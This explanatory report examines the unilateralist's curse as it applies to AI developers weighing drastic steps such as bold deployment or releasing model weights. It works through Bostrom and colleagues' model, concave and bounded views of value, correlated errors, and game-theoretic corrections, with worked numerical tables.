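# Drastic action by a single AI developer and the unilateralist's curse

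## The question: one developer, a drastic step, consequences for everyone

The unilateralist's curse arises when several people or organisations can each take a step that affects everybody. If even one of them judges the step worthwhile, it happens, whatever the others think. Such steps therefore happen too often, even when everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) is the standard treatment of the problem. In one of its examples, twenty nations can each cool the planet by emitting sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the average global temperature drops by almost a degree. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the idea to artificial intelligence. It argues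 that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious of them may decide for everyone.

Suppose five AI developers have each built a system powerful enough to change the world. Deploying one might bring great benefit, such as cures for most diseases, or it might do irreversible harm. Any of the five can deploy its system without the others being able to stop it, and the result would affect everyone. Each developer wants what is best for humanity and doesn't mind who brings it about.

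That last assumption is unrealistic, but it excludes a separate problem. Real developers compete, and competition can produce reckless deployment without any error of judgment. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals who would suffer equally from a catastrophe, whichever of them caused it. This shared harm cancels out of each rival's decision about when to deploy, so both deploy early even where the risk-adjusted return is negative. The five developers in the example have no prize to compete for, so if one of them deploys when it shouldn't, the cause must be its estimates or its values.

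"Deploying" can stand for several kinds of step. One is a pivotal act, a single action that decisively moves humanity off a dangerous path, usually imagined as the work of a developer with powerful AI. Another is a bold deployment, in which a developer puts a system into wide use before anyone knows how it will behave there. A developer might also publish its model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, which nobody can recall once strangers have copied them. Irreversibility makes the problem worse, but the problem also exists when others can undo the step. Bostrom and colleagues point out that undoing it still wastes resources, and that the damage may come before anyone notices.

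### Expected value, and two kinds of spread

A step with an uncertain result is usually judged by its expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* gives the example of someone choosing between two bird reserves. One guarantees 10 new species, while the other offers a 60% chance of 20 and a 40% chance of none. The expected value of the gamble is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 species, which is more than the certain 10, so the gamble is the better choice by this rule. Many people would still take the 10, and it is hard to call them unreasonable. Some rival theories of choice allow a risk-averse person to give the worse outcomes extra weight.

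The same arithmetic applies to the five developers. Suppose a successful deployment is worth 50 units to the world, a failed one does 100 units of harm, and holding back counts as zero. With a 60% chance of success, the expected value of deploying is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10. With a 70% chance, it is +5. A developer that goes by expected value will deploy if it estimates the chance of success at more than two in three.

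Suppose the right figure is 60%, the one a careful assessor would reach with all the relevant information. The developers study the question separately and arrive at 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%. Their average is exactly right. But their estimates of the expected value are −25, −17.5, −10, −2.5 and +5, so four of them hold back and the fifth deploys, exposing everyone to a gamble with an expected value of −10.

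These numbers contain two spreads that are easy to confuse. The first is the *variance* of the outcome, which will be either +50 or −100. A high-variance action has possible outcomes that lie very far apart, from very good to catastrophic. The second is the spread of the developers' estimates, which run from −25 to +5 around a true expected value of −10. The gap between an estimate and the true value is its *estimation error*, which is +15 for the fifth developer.

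Removing the spread in estimates, and then the spread in outcomes, shows that the curse depends only on estimation error. Suppose all five developers know that the chance of success is 60%. Deployment is as much of a gamble as before, but nobody's estimate of its value is positive, so nobody deploys. Now suppose instead that deployment is certain to do 10 units of harm, but the developers' estimates of its value still run from −25 to +5. The fifth developer still deploys. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) use the phrase "true expectation value" in an endnote to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the same paper. The phrase fits this reading, since the value the developers are trying to estimate may itself be an average over very different outcomes.

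Variance still matters to the five developers because it increases the expected loss from a mistaken deployment, though it doesn't make the mistake more likely. If both outcomes were a hundred times larger, success would be worth 5,000 and failure would lose 10,000. The dividing line would remain at two in three, and the same developer would cross it, but the expected loss would grow from 10 units to 1,000. Estimates of drastic steps also seem likely to scatter more widely than estimates of ordinary ones, because there are few precedents to learn from. If so, steps with high variance will tend to come with large estimation errors too, but the lack of precedents would cause those errors, not the variance itself.

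### Linear, concave and bounded value

This report has so far used units of value without explaining where they come from. Somebody has to decide how much better one outcome is than another, and reasonable people disagree widely about this when the outcomes include the whole future of humanity.

On a *linear* view, twice as much of a good thing is always twice as valuable. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from a calculation of this kind that counts only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have on average 40 more years to live without superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 more years on average. If every year counts equally, launching superintelligence at once raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400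 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody. This holds for any *x* below about 97%.

Bostrom himself observes that most people don't value years of life this way. Few would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails, and many would still refuse if heads also brought a small bonus. Their attitude is *concave*, meaning that each further gain adds less value than the one before. When he builds this into his model, the recommended launch generally becomes more cautious. A view is also *bounded* if it puts a ceiling on total value that no quantity of good things can exceed.

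The difference is clearest in a choice between a decent future and a gamble on a much larger one. The decent future is safe and flourishing but far short of the best that humanity could achieve. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes such a future, which it calls common-sense utopia, where a hundred billion people live at any one time, free and wonderfully happy, with war replaced by bargaining and the Earth restored to a natural paradise. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, the philosopher William MacAskill put figures on the choice. One can have the decent future for certain, or a 10% chance of a future 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction.

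If the decent future has a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0, then on the linear view the larger future is worth 20. The gamble is therefore worth 0.1 × 20 = 2, and anyone who goes by expected value should take it. On a bounded view where the decent future already has 80% of all possible value, the larger future is worth at most 1.25 and the gamble at most 0.125, so the decent future is better. Both views use the same probabilities and differ only in how much they value the larger future. MacAskill thought it problematic to choose the gamble, but he added that views on which value diminishes also have serious problems, and that he had no position he was happy with.

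Forethought, a research organisation, uses this sort of choice to measure the value of a future. Extinction counts as 0 and the best feasible future as 1. Any other future has a value of p if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best future and extinction otherwise. As an illustration, Forethought gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on a bounded one. Someone with the linear view would give up a certain common-sense utopia for any chance of the best future above one in ten thousand, while someone with the bounded view would want a chance above 80%.

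But some concave views don't lead to caution. Suppose value grows with the square root of the size of the future, so that a future four times as large is twice as good. This view is concave but puts no ceiling on value. For two sizes of prize, the table shows how likely the best future must be before the gamble beats the decent future. For the bounded view, it uses a curve that gives the decent future 80% of the maximum value.

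| How value grows with size | Best future is 20 times as large | Best future is 10,000 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5% | 0.01% |
| Square root (concave, no ceiling) | about 22% | 1% |
| Bounded | about 81% | about 80% |

At a 10% chance, someone with the square-root view turns down the smaller prize and gambles for the larger one. The bounded view is the only one under which the size of the prize hardly matters. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar division when it examines how much extinction risk a social planner should tolerate for the sake of AI-driven growth. The answer depends on a parameter for how fast the value of extra consumption falls. When the parameter is above 1, the planner tolerates very little risk, however fast the growth. At 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, and the amount depends more on the growth rate. In the utility function that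 economists most often use with such a parameter, utility has a ceiling only when the parameter is above 1. A concave view would therefore restrain a developer only if it curves sharply enough to give the decent future most of the value of the best one.

A developer could also accept the linear sums and still hold back. A gamble is better, in Forethought's sense, if one should hope for it. But choosing it may be wrong, for instance because nobody is entitled to take large risks on behalf of other people.

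### The claim

The claim to be examined is that a developer who acts alone is prone to overrate a drastic step, and that valuing the future linearly makes this worse. The first part of the claim comes from how the example selects who acts. Of the five developers, the one with the highest estimate deploys, and the highest of five estimates is more likely than the others to be too high.

Linear value also puts the dividing line at probabilities so small that judgment is at its weakest and tiny errors can change the decision. Take the prize that is 10,000 times as large as the decent future, and suppose the true chance of winning it is 0.005%, or one in twenty thousand. A developer with linear value should decline, since it needs a chance above 0.01%. But if it mistakenly puts the chance at 0.02%, it will gamble away the decent future because of an error of 0.015 percentage points. People probably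 cannot tell such probabilities apart for an unprecedented event. A developer with the bounded view would have to be wrong by about 80 percentage points to make the same choice.

Linear value, however, is a matter of values rather than an estimation error. If the chance of the enormous prize really were 10%, five developers with linear value could all estimate it correctly, all want to gamble, and all be right by their own values. Someone who objected would be objecting to those values. If only one of the five held the linear view, that developer's values would prevail over those of the other four, much as the highest estimate prevails in the original example. Rendall and colleagues similarly expect some developers to gamble on superintelligence without giving priority to safety, because they think its potential benefits are large enough to lead some to do so. Sharing evidence might bring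 five differing estimates closer together, but there is no reason to think it would narrow a disagreement about how much a larger future is worth.

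## The unilateralist's curse: how honest errors add up to too much action

The fifth developer in the example deployed because its estimate happened to be the highest. Bostrom and colleagues generalise such cases with a short model that gives the chance of a mistaken action for any number of actors and any amount of harm.

### The model

Suppose each of N actors can take a step alone. The step's true value, V*, is its net effect on the common good, which is the same whoever acts. Nobody knows V*. Each actor estimates it as V* plus an error d, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and come from the same distribution. F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x.

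Now take a bad step, for which V* is negative. An actor holds back if V* + d is zero or less, which is the same as saying that d is no greater than −V*. The probability of this is F(−V*). Nothing happens only if all N actors hold back, and because their errors are independent, the probability of that is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one of them acts is whatever remains:

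P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues work this out for errors that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of such errors lie between −1 and +1. Value is measured in the same units, so V* = −1 describes a step whose harm is about the size of a typical error in judging its value. A lone actor holds back from such a step with probability 0.841 and so takes it 15.9% of the time. With four actors, the chance that all hold back is 0.841 to the fourth power, or 0.501, so the step happens 49.9% of the time. They say that four actors are enough to pass 50%, which is true to within a rounding error. With five actors, the step happens 57.8% of the time.

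The five developers were close to this case. The true value of deploying was −10, and their errors ranged from −15 to +15, with a standard deviation of about 10.6. A group like theirs would deploy by mistake more than half the time.

The next table gives P for steps of different value and for groups of different sizes.

| True value of the step | 1 actor | 5 actors | 10 actors | 20 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
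| −0.5 | 30.9% | 84.2% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 57.8% | 82.2% | 96.8% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 10.9% | 20.6% | 36.9% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.7% |

P approaches 1 as the number of actors grows. Bostrom and colleagues prove this in an endnote to the 2013 version, with one exception. If errors have an upper limit and the step's net harm exceeds that limit, no actor will misjudge the step badly enough to take it, however many actors there are.

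The table also shows that a step's true value can matter more than the number of actors. Twenty actors are less likely to take a step worth −3 than one actor is to take a step worth −1. Multiplying P by the harm gives the expected loss, which for five actors is 0.42 at −0.5, 0.58 at −1, 0.22 at −2 and only 0.02 at −3. The expected loss is therefore largest when the harm is about the size of a typical error. Such steps do real damage, and they are close enough to worthwhile that someone in the group will probably misjudge them. With twenty actors, the expected loss peaks at about −1.4 and is roughly twice as large.

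The curse can apply to catastrophic steps too. Value is measured in units of the typical error, so a step that does enormous harm still counts as −1 if people's estimates of it are typically wrong by the same enormous amount. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, expects errors this large for tail risks, which are small chances of extreme harm, because estimates of them depend heavily on whichever model an actor prefers.

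Extra actors help when a step is good. If V* = +1, a lone actor wrongly holds back 15.9% of the time, but all five do so only about once in ten thousand cases. Extra actors also make it more likely that someone takes a bad step. Suppose steps worth +1 and −1 come along equally often. One actor gains 0.34 units per opportunity on average, and two actors gain the same, but three gain only 0.30 and five only 0.21. Adding a second actor does exactly as much good on the good steps as harm on the bad ones, and each actor after that does more harm than good.

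### Neither selfishness nor bias

The actors in the model, like the five developers, care only about the common good. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this point to frontier AI companies. Even if they were purely altruistic, having more of them act without coordination and with imperfect knowledge would raise the odds that one makes a catastrophic error. Self-interest would add more ways to go wrong, since what is good for a firm may be bad for everyone, and a firm can misjudge what is good for itself.

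No individual actor is biased towards action, since each is as likely to underestimate the step's value as to overestimate it. The group is biased towards action because the step is taken if the actor with the highest estimate thinks it worthwhile, even if all the others don't.

Real people may well be optimists, but Bostrom and colleagues treat optimism as a separate problem because it could lead even a lone actor to take a very harmful step. Pessimism gives some protection, which weakens as the number of actors grows. If every actor underestimates the step's value by one standard deviation, a step worth −1 looks on average like −2. The chance that at least one of eight such actors takes it is still 16.8%, slightly higher than for one unbiased actor. Within a certain range, the curse and a general excess of caution could roughly cancel out, although Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this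 is rare.

Bostrom and colleagues add that even when others can undo a step, actors who disagree may keep taking and undoing it, which leaves everyone worse off.

### The examples, and how well they fit

In the geoengineering example, the lone nation that cools the planet need not be unusually reckless. If each of the twenty nations had only a 5% chance of wrongly judging the project worthwhile, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Armstrong observes that most large cities could afford the project. If a hundred cities each had an independent 5% chance of making the same error, the chance that at least one did would be over 99%.

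Yet Armstrong also finds it hard to believe that a single city would do this over the world's objections. Countries have long experience of negotiating about such things, and negotiating requires them to share information and compare estimates. Many steps are also only the start of a longer process. Armstrong argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangerous ones. The formula assumes that one actor's decision affects everyone without any further check. Armstrong thinks this is closest to true for tail risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and in 2016 he expected future AI to be all three.

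The historical cases are messier than the model. Until the late 1970s, the few governments that knew how a hydrogen bomb worked had each kept it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism from outside government and published it, believing that the public needed to scrutinise nuclear policy. MTSU's encyclopedia article *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* gives details that the founding paper leaves out. In March 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine from publishing, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could lead to thermonuclear war. But physicists at a national laboratory had written to a senator, listing published sources that gave the secret away, and seven newspapers printed their letter even though the Department of Energy had classified it. Another newspaper printed a private citizen's letter that disclosed the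 secret. The government gave up, and the magazine's article appeared in November. The court had restrained only one of several actors who could reveal the secret. Bostrom and colleagues say that it may be too soon to tell whether publication did net harm.

They are more confident about Australia's rabbits. In their account, the country had virtually no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who wanted rabbits to hunt, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. This suggests that others had wisely held back, but Peacock and Abbott (2013), in *The role of quoll (Dasyurus) predation in the outcome of pre-1900 introductions*, found more than 90 records of people importing, selling, moving or releasing rabbits in Australia before Austin's release. Most of the early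 releases came to nothing, and Peacock and Abbott attribute much of this to quolls, which are small native predators.

Later genetic work supports the idea that Austin's release was special. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, examined 62 mainland rabbits and traced 57 of them, a closely related group, to the 24 animals that arrived for Austin. Austin's rabbits had wild ancestry, while the earlier arrivals were mostly domestic, and Alves and colleagues think this made Austin's better suited to the bush. So one person's decision was enough to transform a continent. But the case lacks a group of cautious people who had judged the step unwise. By 1859 rabbits had been mostly harmless for seventy years, so people had some reason to expect more of the same, and everybody would have shared this error.

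The case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat is closer to the model, because he meant well, could act alone and later identified the errors in his own estimate. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell no one. Other scientists were doing similar experiments and may have kept quiet for similar reasons. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that a German bomb was likely enough to justify speaking, and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively.

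### The spoiler case

Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can undertake *or spoil* an initiative, whatever the others think. When any one member can block an initiative, the curse has the opposite effect, and too few good initiatives go ahead. In Norse mythology, for example, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the beloved god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr remains in the underworld.

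The same arithmetic applies when any one actor can block a good action. Suppose a treaty worth +1 needs signatures from five governments that all want what is best for the world. If each has a 15.9% chance of wrongly judging the treaty harmful, the chance that at least one refuses to sign is 57.8%. The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members, each with a veto. Many vetoes plainly serve national interests, but not all have to. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would hinder peace talks. If that judgment was sincere, it concerned the common good, and the other members could not override it whether it was right or wrong.

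Some situations can be described as either a lone action or a lone veto. If five developers consider a joint pause, any one of them can spoil it by deploying, which is the same event as taking the drastic step alone. The probabilities are the same under either description. Requiring the consent of all five before anyone deploys would change them. It would cut the chance of a deployment worth −1 from 57.8% to about one in ten thousand, but it would also block a deployment worth +1 more often than not. For this reason, under the proposed remedy, a principle of conformity, actors should hold back from lone vetoes as well as from lone action.

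### Auctions, juries and races

Economists knew of a similar problem, the winner's curse, long before 2013. Thaler (1988) credits three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield with first discussing it in 1971, and describes how to produce it in a classroom. A teacher auctions a jar of coins to the students. Very probably, the average bid will be well below the value of the coins, because people dislike risk, but the winning bid will be above that value. The highest bidder tends to be the one who has overestimated the most. The students are cautious as a group, much like the pessimists above, but the winner still overpays.

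The main difference is that a bidder wants the coins for herself, while an actor in a unilateralist situation wants what is best for everyone. The losses also fall differently. A student who overbids loses her own money and may learn from it, whereas a developer that deploys wrongly spreads the loss over everyone, including those who judged correctly. A sensible bidder allows for the curse by bidding less, and a careful developer might likewise require a higher estimate of the value of deploying before it acts.

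The unilateralist's curse is compatible with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that a majority of a large group will almost certainly choose correctly between two options. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the original theorem assumes that the voters are equally competent, that each is more likely to be right than wrong, and that they judge independently. The five actors facing a step worth −1 meet these conditions, as each is right 84.1% of the time. If they voted, the majority would wrongly approve the step only 3.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% when the same people, with the same information, can each act alone. The result of a majority vote depends on the middle estimate, which becomes more reliable as the group grows. When anyone can act alone, the result depends on the highest estimate, which is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high with five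 actors and 1.87 with twenty.

Competitive racing is easier to confuse with the curse, partly because Tan uses the same name for it. In Tan's model, a developer that believes itself safer than its rival becomes more willing to deploy first as the catastrophe it fears becomes more severe, because it would rather take the risk itself than leave it to someone more careless. This cannot happen in the model of Bostrom and colleagues, where the step has the same value whoever takes it.

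If everyone knew that deploying had a negative value, the curse would disappear, as it did for the five developers, but a race could continue. Each rival compares its own deployment with the other's, and holding back doesn't guarantee that nobody deploys. The curse and a race can also combine. If each of two rivals believes it is the safer one, at least one of them is wrong, and the race is then partly caused by an estimation error.

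### When developers make the same mistakes

The formula depends on errors being independent, which is doubtful for AI developers. They read much of the same research, hire from one another and share much of their professional culture. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in an endnote that information is unlikely to be independent in actual cases, and that allowing for this makes the model far more complex.

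A simple version is still manageable. Each developer's error is the sum of a part that all developers share and a part of its own. The correlation between any two developers' errors is then the shared part's fraction of the variance. The total spread is the same as before, so each developer alone still takes a step worth −1 with probability 15.9%. The chance that at least one of them takes it is now as follows.

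| Number of developers | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 47.9% | 38.0% | 15.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 78.8% | 58.3% | 15.9% |

Adding developers raises the risk less when their estimates are correlated. At a correlation of 0.6, twenty developers are about as dangerous as five independent ones. At a correlation of 1, all the developers have the same estimate, so there is effectively one judge and the curse disappears.

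Correlated errors make free action safer, but they make voting worse. At a correlation of 0.6, a majority of five wrongly approves the step 11.8% of the time, up from 3.1%. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model errors in the same way and prove that as the correlation nears 1, every rule from "one approval is enough" to "all must approve" comes to perform like a single judge. They also measured the correlation among 28 language models that judged whether claims, solutions and programs were correct. It averaged about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. The figure for developers' boards of directors could be quite different, but the figure for language models would bear on developers directly if they came to rely on such models to assess their own systems.

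When developers' errors are correlated, the risk of a bad step is lower than the original formula implies, but each additional developer still raises it. As long as part of each error is private, and private errors can be of any size, another developer always adds another chance of an unusually high estimate. At a correlation of 0.6, at least one of a hundred developers would take the bad step about 76% of the time. In voting, by contrast, correlation limits how much additional voters can help. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that when voters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand voters give a vote share no steadier than about ten independent voters would.

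Correlation between developers' random errors does not remove a bias they all share. Suppose all five developers overestimate the step by one standard deviation, on top of their random errors, so that a step worth −1 looks on average like 0. Each developer then has a 50% chance of taking it. If their random errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts is 96.9%. Even if those errors are identical, the chance is still 50%, more than three times the 15.9% for a single unbiased developer.

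There is some reason to expect a bias of this kind. Bostrom and colleagues remark that people who judge an initiative to be a bad idea may stop developing the ability to carry it out. The people able to build very powerful AI would then disproportionately be those who think it worth building. Agreement among them would be weak evidence that they were right, since five developers with the same optimism and the same random errors would always agree and would still take the harmful step half the time.

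## Whether a careful actor can correct for the curse alone

A developer that knows about the curse can try to correct for it by deploying only if its estimate of the net benefit is more than barely positive. It doesn't need to talk to its rivals or even know who they are. Bostrom and colleagues show that this correction works well in their model if every actor applies it. It is less clear whether the correction works when the evidence is cruder than in the model, or whether real people and organisations reason in the way it requires.

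### Deciding as if nobody else will act

A developer among the five with a slightly positive estimate of the value of deploying should first consider when its decision matters. If another developer deploys, everyone gets the consequences anyway, so its decision matters only if the other four hold back. It doesn't know whether they will, but it can decide as though they had, which game theorists call conditioning on being decisive. Four equally competent developers who hold back have probably seen evidence against deploying, so the developer has to weigh their restraint against its own favourable estimate.

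Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much extra caution this calls for in a simple case. The values of possible steps follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so good and bad steps are equally common. The errors follow a bell curve of the same width. Each actor goes ahead only if its estimate is above a threshold T, which is the same for all. The 2013 version by Bostrom and colleagues defines the best threshold as the T that maximises

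∫ V · P(V) · [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

Here P(V) measures how often steps of value V arise, and the term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N actors has an estimate above T. The integral is the average gain to the world per opportunity. The best threshold is zero for a lone actor, 0.54 for two actors, 1 for four and about 1.13 for five.

Half of the variation in estimates comes from error, so a lone actor with an estimate of 1.13 should expect the step to be worth about 0.57. If the actor is one of five, it must also assume that the other four estimates were below 1.13, which lowers the expected value to zero. With any lower estimate, the expected value would be negative. The fifth developer in the original example estimated the value of deploying at +5, less than half the typical error of 10.6, so it would have held back under this rule.

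If all five actors use the threshold, a step worth −1 happens 8% of the time, compared with 57.8% for naive actors, who go ahead on any positive estimate. A step worth −0.5 happens 23% of the time instead of 84%. But the group also misses about 5% of steps worth +1 and about 22% of steps worth +0.5, which naive actors would almost never miss. The next table shows the average gain per opportunity, counting both kinds of mistake.

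| Who decides, and how | Average gain per opportunity |
|---|---|
| Five actors, each acting on any positive estimate | 0.21 |
| One actor, acting on any positive estimate | 0.28 |
| Five actors, each with a threshold of 1.13 | 0.33 |
| Five actors who pool all their evidence | 0.36 |
| Someone who knows the true value | 0.40 |

In this model, careful actors can largely remove the curse without communicating. Five of them do better than one actor alone, and nearly as well as they could by sharing everything they know, whereas five naive actors do worse than one.

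A sensible bidder corrects for the winner's curse in the same way. She works out what the item would be worth to her if everyone else had a lower estimate, since only then will she win, and lowers her bid accordingly. Economists call this bid shading. Armstrong points out that actors who can each block a project should do the reverse and raise their estimates of its benefit. In the two-actor case, an actor should veto the project only if its estimate is below −0.54.

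The size of the correction depends on why the others would hold back. If all five developers made exactly the same errors, the restraint of the other four would add no information, and the right threshold would be zero again. Inaction is also weak evidence about a step's value if the other developers have not finished building their systems or have never considered the step. A developer that mistakes this inaction for disapproval will be too cautious.

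Bostrom and colleagues themselves question whether the method is practical. People at best roughly approximate the ideal reasoners in the model, and they can seldom express the value of a real action as a single number to compare with someone else's. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a more ambitious route to agreement, based on Robert Aumann's proof that ideally rational people who start from the same probabilities cannot disagree once their current opinions are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each person knows the opinions, knows that the others know them, and so on. Such agreement would remove the curse, but real people start from different assumptions, and making everyone's honest opinion common knowledge may be as hard as sharing the evidence itself.

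### What happens when everyone reasons this way

The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that informal discussions of the curse leave out one of its conditions, which is that actors simply follow their own judgment. A rational altruist, it argues, wouldn't do that. The essay accepts the founding paper's mathematics but works out what rational actors would do instead, using a 1998 analysis of jury voting by the economists Feddersen and Pesendorfer.

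This example comes from the founding paper on the unilateralist's curse. Scientists developing an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences or help someone build a weapon. Suppose there are 15 scientists and any of them can publish. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad overall, and wrongly publishing is exactly as bad as wrongly keeping quiet. Each scientist has a private impression that is right 75% of the time, and the impressions are independent.

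An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Naive publication, in which each scientist publishes if her own impression is favourable, is not an equilibrium. A scientist's decision to publish affects the outcome only if the other 14 stay silent, and if they are naive, all 14 must have unfavourable impressions. Each impression shifts the odds by a factor of three. Her favourable impression cancels one of theirs, which leaves 13 unfavourable ones and odds of about 1.6 million to one that publication would do harm, so she would do better to stay silent.

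The others can also reason their way to staying silent, but universal silence isn't an equilibrium either, at least when mistakes in both directions are equally bad. If they all stay silent whatever they think, their silence is no evidence about the virus. A scientist with a favourable impression then has only that impression to go on, and it gives publication a 75% chance of being good, so she should publish.

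One of these simple rules can be stable if the stakes are different. If harm would be so bad that a scientist should publish only when more than 75% confident, no single impression is enough to justify publishing, and it is an equilibrium for everyone to stay silent. Now suppose there are only three scientists and the possible benefit is more than three times the possible harm. A scientist who has a favourable impression and supposes that the other two have unfavourable ones should put the chance of a good result at 25%. She should still publish, even though she thinks publishing will probably do harm.

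When the stakes are even, the equilibrium in which all 15 scientists follow the same strategy requires them to randomise. A scientist with an unfavourable impression stays silent, and one with a favourable impression publishes with some probability σ. For her to be willing to randomise, publishing and staying silent must look equally good to her. This happens when the silence of the other 14 exactly cancels her own impression:

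3 × [(1 − 0.75σ) / (1 − 0.25σ)]^14 = 1

The 3 is the odds in favour of publication given her own impression. The fraction is the probability that another scientist stays silent when publication would be good, divided by the probability that she stays silent when it would be bad. The solution is σ = 0.145, so a scientist who thinks publication would be good publishes about 14.5% of the time. The table compares the results with those of other ways of deciding.

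| Who decides, and how | Harmful discovery published | Useful discovery withheld | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 scientists, each following her own impression | 98.7% | almost never | 49.3% |
| 15 scientists in the equilibrium | 42.6% | 17.7% | 30.2% |
| One scientist, following her own impression | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 15 scientists, by majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Rational scientists, however many there are, avoid the near-certain disaster that naive ones produce. As the group grows, each becomes less likely to publish, and the chance that a harmful discovery is published settles at about 42%. But the group still publishes about 62% of the time, when the right figure is 50%, so some bias towards action remains. The essay calls rational unilateralists "still rather lousy". Fifteen of them make more mistakes than one scientist would alone, and far more than the same 15 would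 by voting.

When the potential harm is greater, the mistakes shift towards inaction. Suppose the 15 scientists faced the stakes from the original example, where success gains 50 units and failure loses 100. In equilibrium, a scientist with a favourable impression would publish less than 6% of the time. A harmful discovery would be published 19% of the time, but a useful one would stay secret 52% of the time.

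Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, shows more generally that when actors have the same values and the same kind of evidence but cannot communicate, the best strategy they could all share is always an equilibrium. An actor who expects the others to follow it therefore can't improve matters by departing from it. Armstrong adds that the actors could plausibly do better if someone assigned them different roles. Among the 15 scientists, for example, the average error falls from 30.2% to 25% if one decides for herself and the other 14 keep quiet.

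Armstrong also shows that when the shared strategy involves randomising, a single actor can change her probabilities without making the expected result worse, so the equilibrium is fragile. If one of the 15 scientists stops randomising and publishes whenever her impression is favourable, a harmful discovery comes out 55% of the time instead of 43%, but a useful one stays secret 5% of the time instead of 18%, and the average error is unchanged. She has no reason to go back to randomising, and any one of the others could have made the same change without raising the average error. If all of them make it, they are naive again, and a harmful discovery almost always comes out.

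### Why strong evidence makes the correction easier

Careful actors do well in Bostrom and colleagues' model and badly in the essay's model because the two assume different kinds of evidence. A scientist in the essay's model knows only whether her impression is favourable. All favourable impressions are equally strong, so she cannot choose to publish only when her evidence is especially strong, and has to leave the decision partly to chance.

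*A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) connects the two models. It lets each juror's impression of the evidence vary by degrees, and shows that there is then an equilibrium in which each juror votes to convict if the evidence of guilt is stronger than a cutoff and to acquit if it is weaker. In typical cases, only a juror exactly at the cutoff randomises. A jury that must be unanimous to convict is a unilateralist situation, since a single juror can prevent a conviction, and the cutoff plays the same role as the threshold T.

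Actors can correct for the curse much better when they know the size of their estimates as well as the sign. Suppose 15 actors face a step that is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and their errors follow a standard normal distribution. A lone actor makes the wrong choice 15.9% of the time. If each of the 15 can see only whether its estimate is positive, the best strategy they can all follow leads to the wrong choice about 22% of the time, which is worse than one actor alone. If each can see the full estimate, all of them should act only on estimates above about 1.76, and the error rate falls to about 3%.

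A developer can correct for the curse alone if it can tell an excellent case for deploying from a merely good one, but not if it has only a hunch in favour. For an unprecedented step, even a detailed numerical estimate may be little better than a hunch.

Assuming that errors follow a bell curve also makes the correction look more effective than it may be. Under a bell curve, very large errors are so rare that a very high estimate nearly always means the step is good. But very large errors may be more common when a whole estimate rests on one doubtful assumption. A very high estimate may then just mean that the analysis has gone badly wrong, so raising the threshold screens out fewer mistakes.

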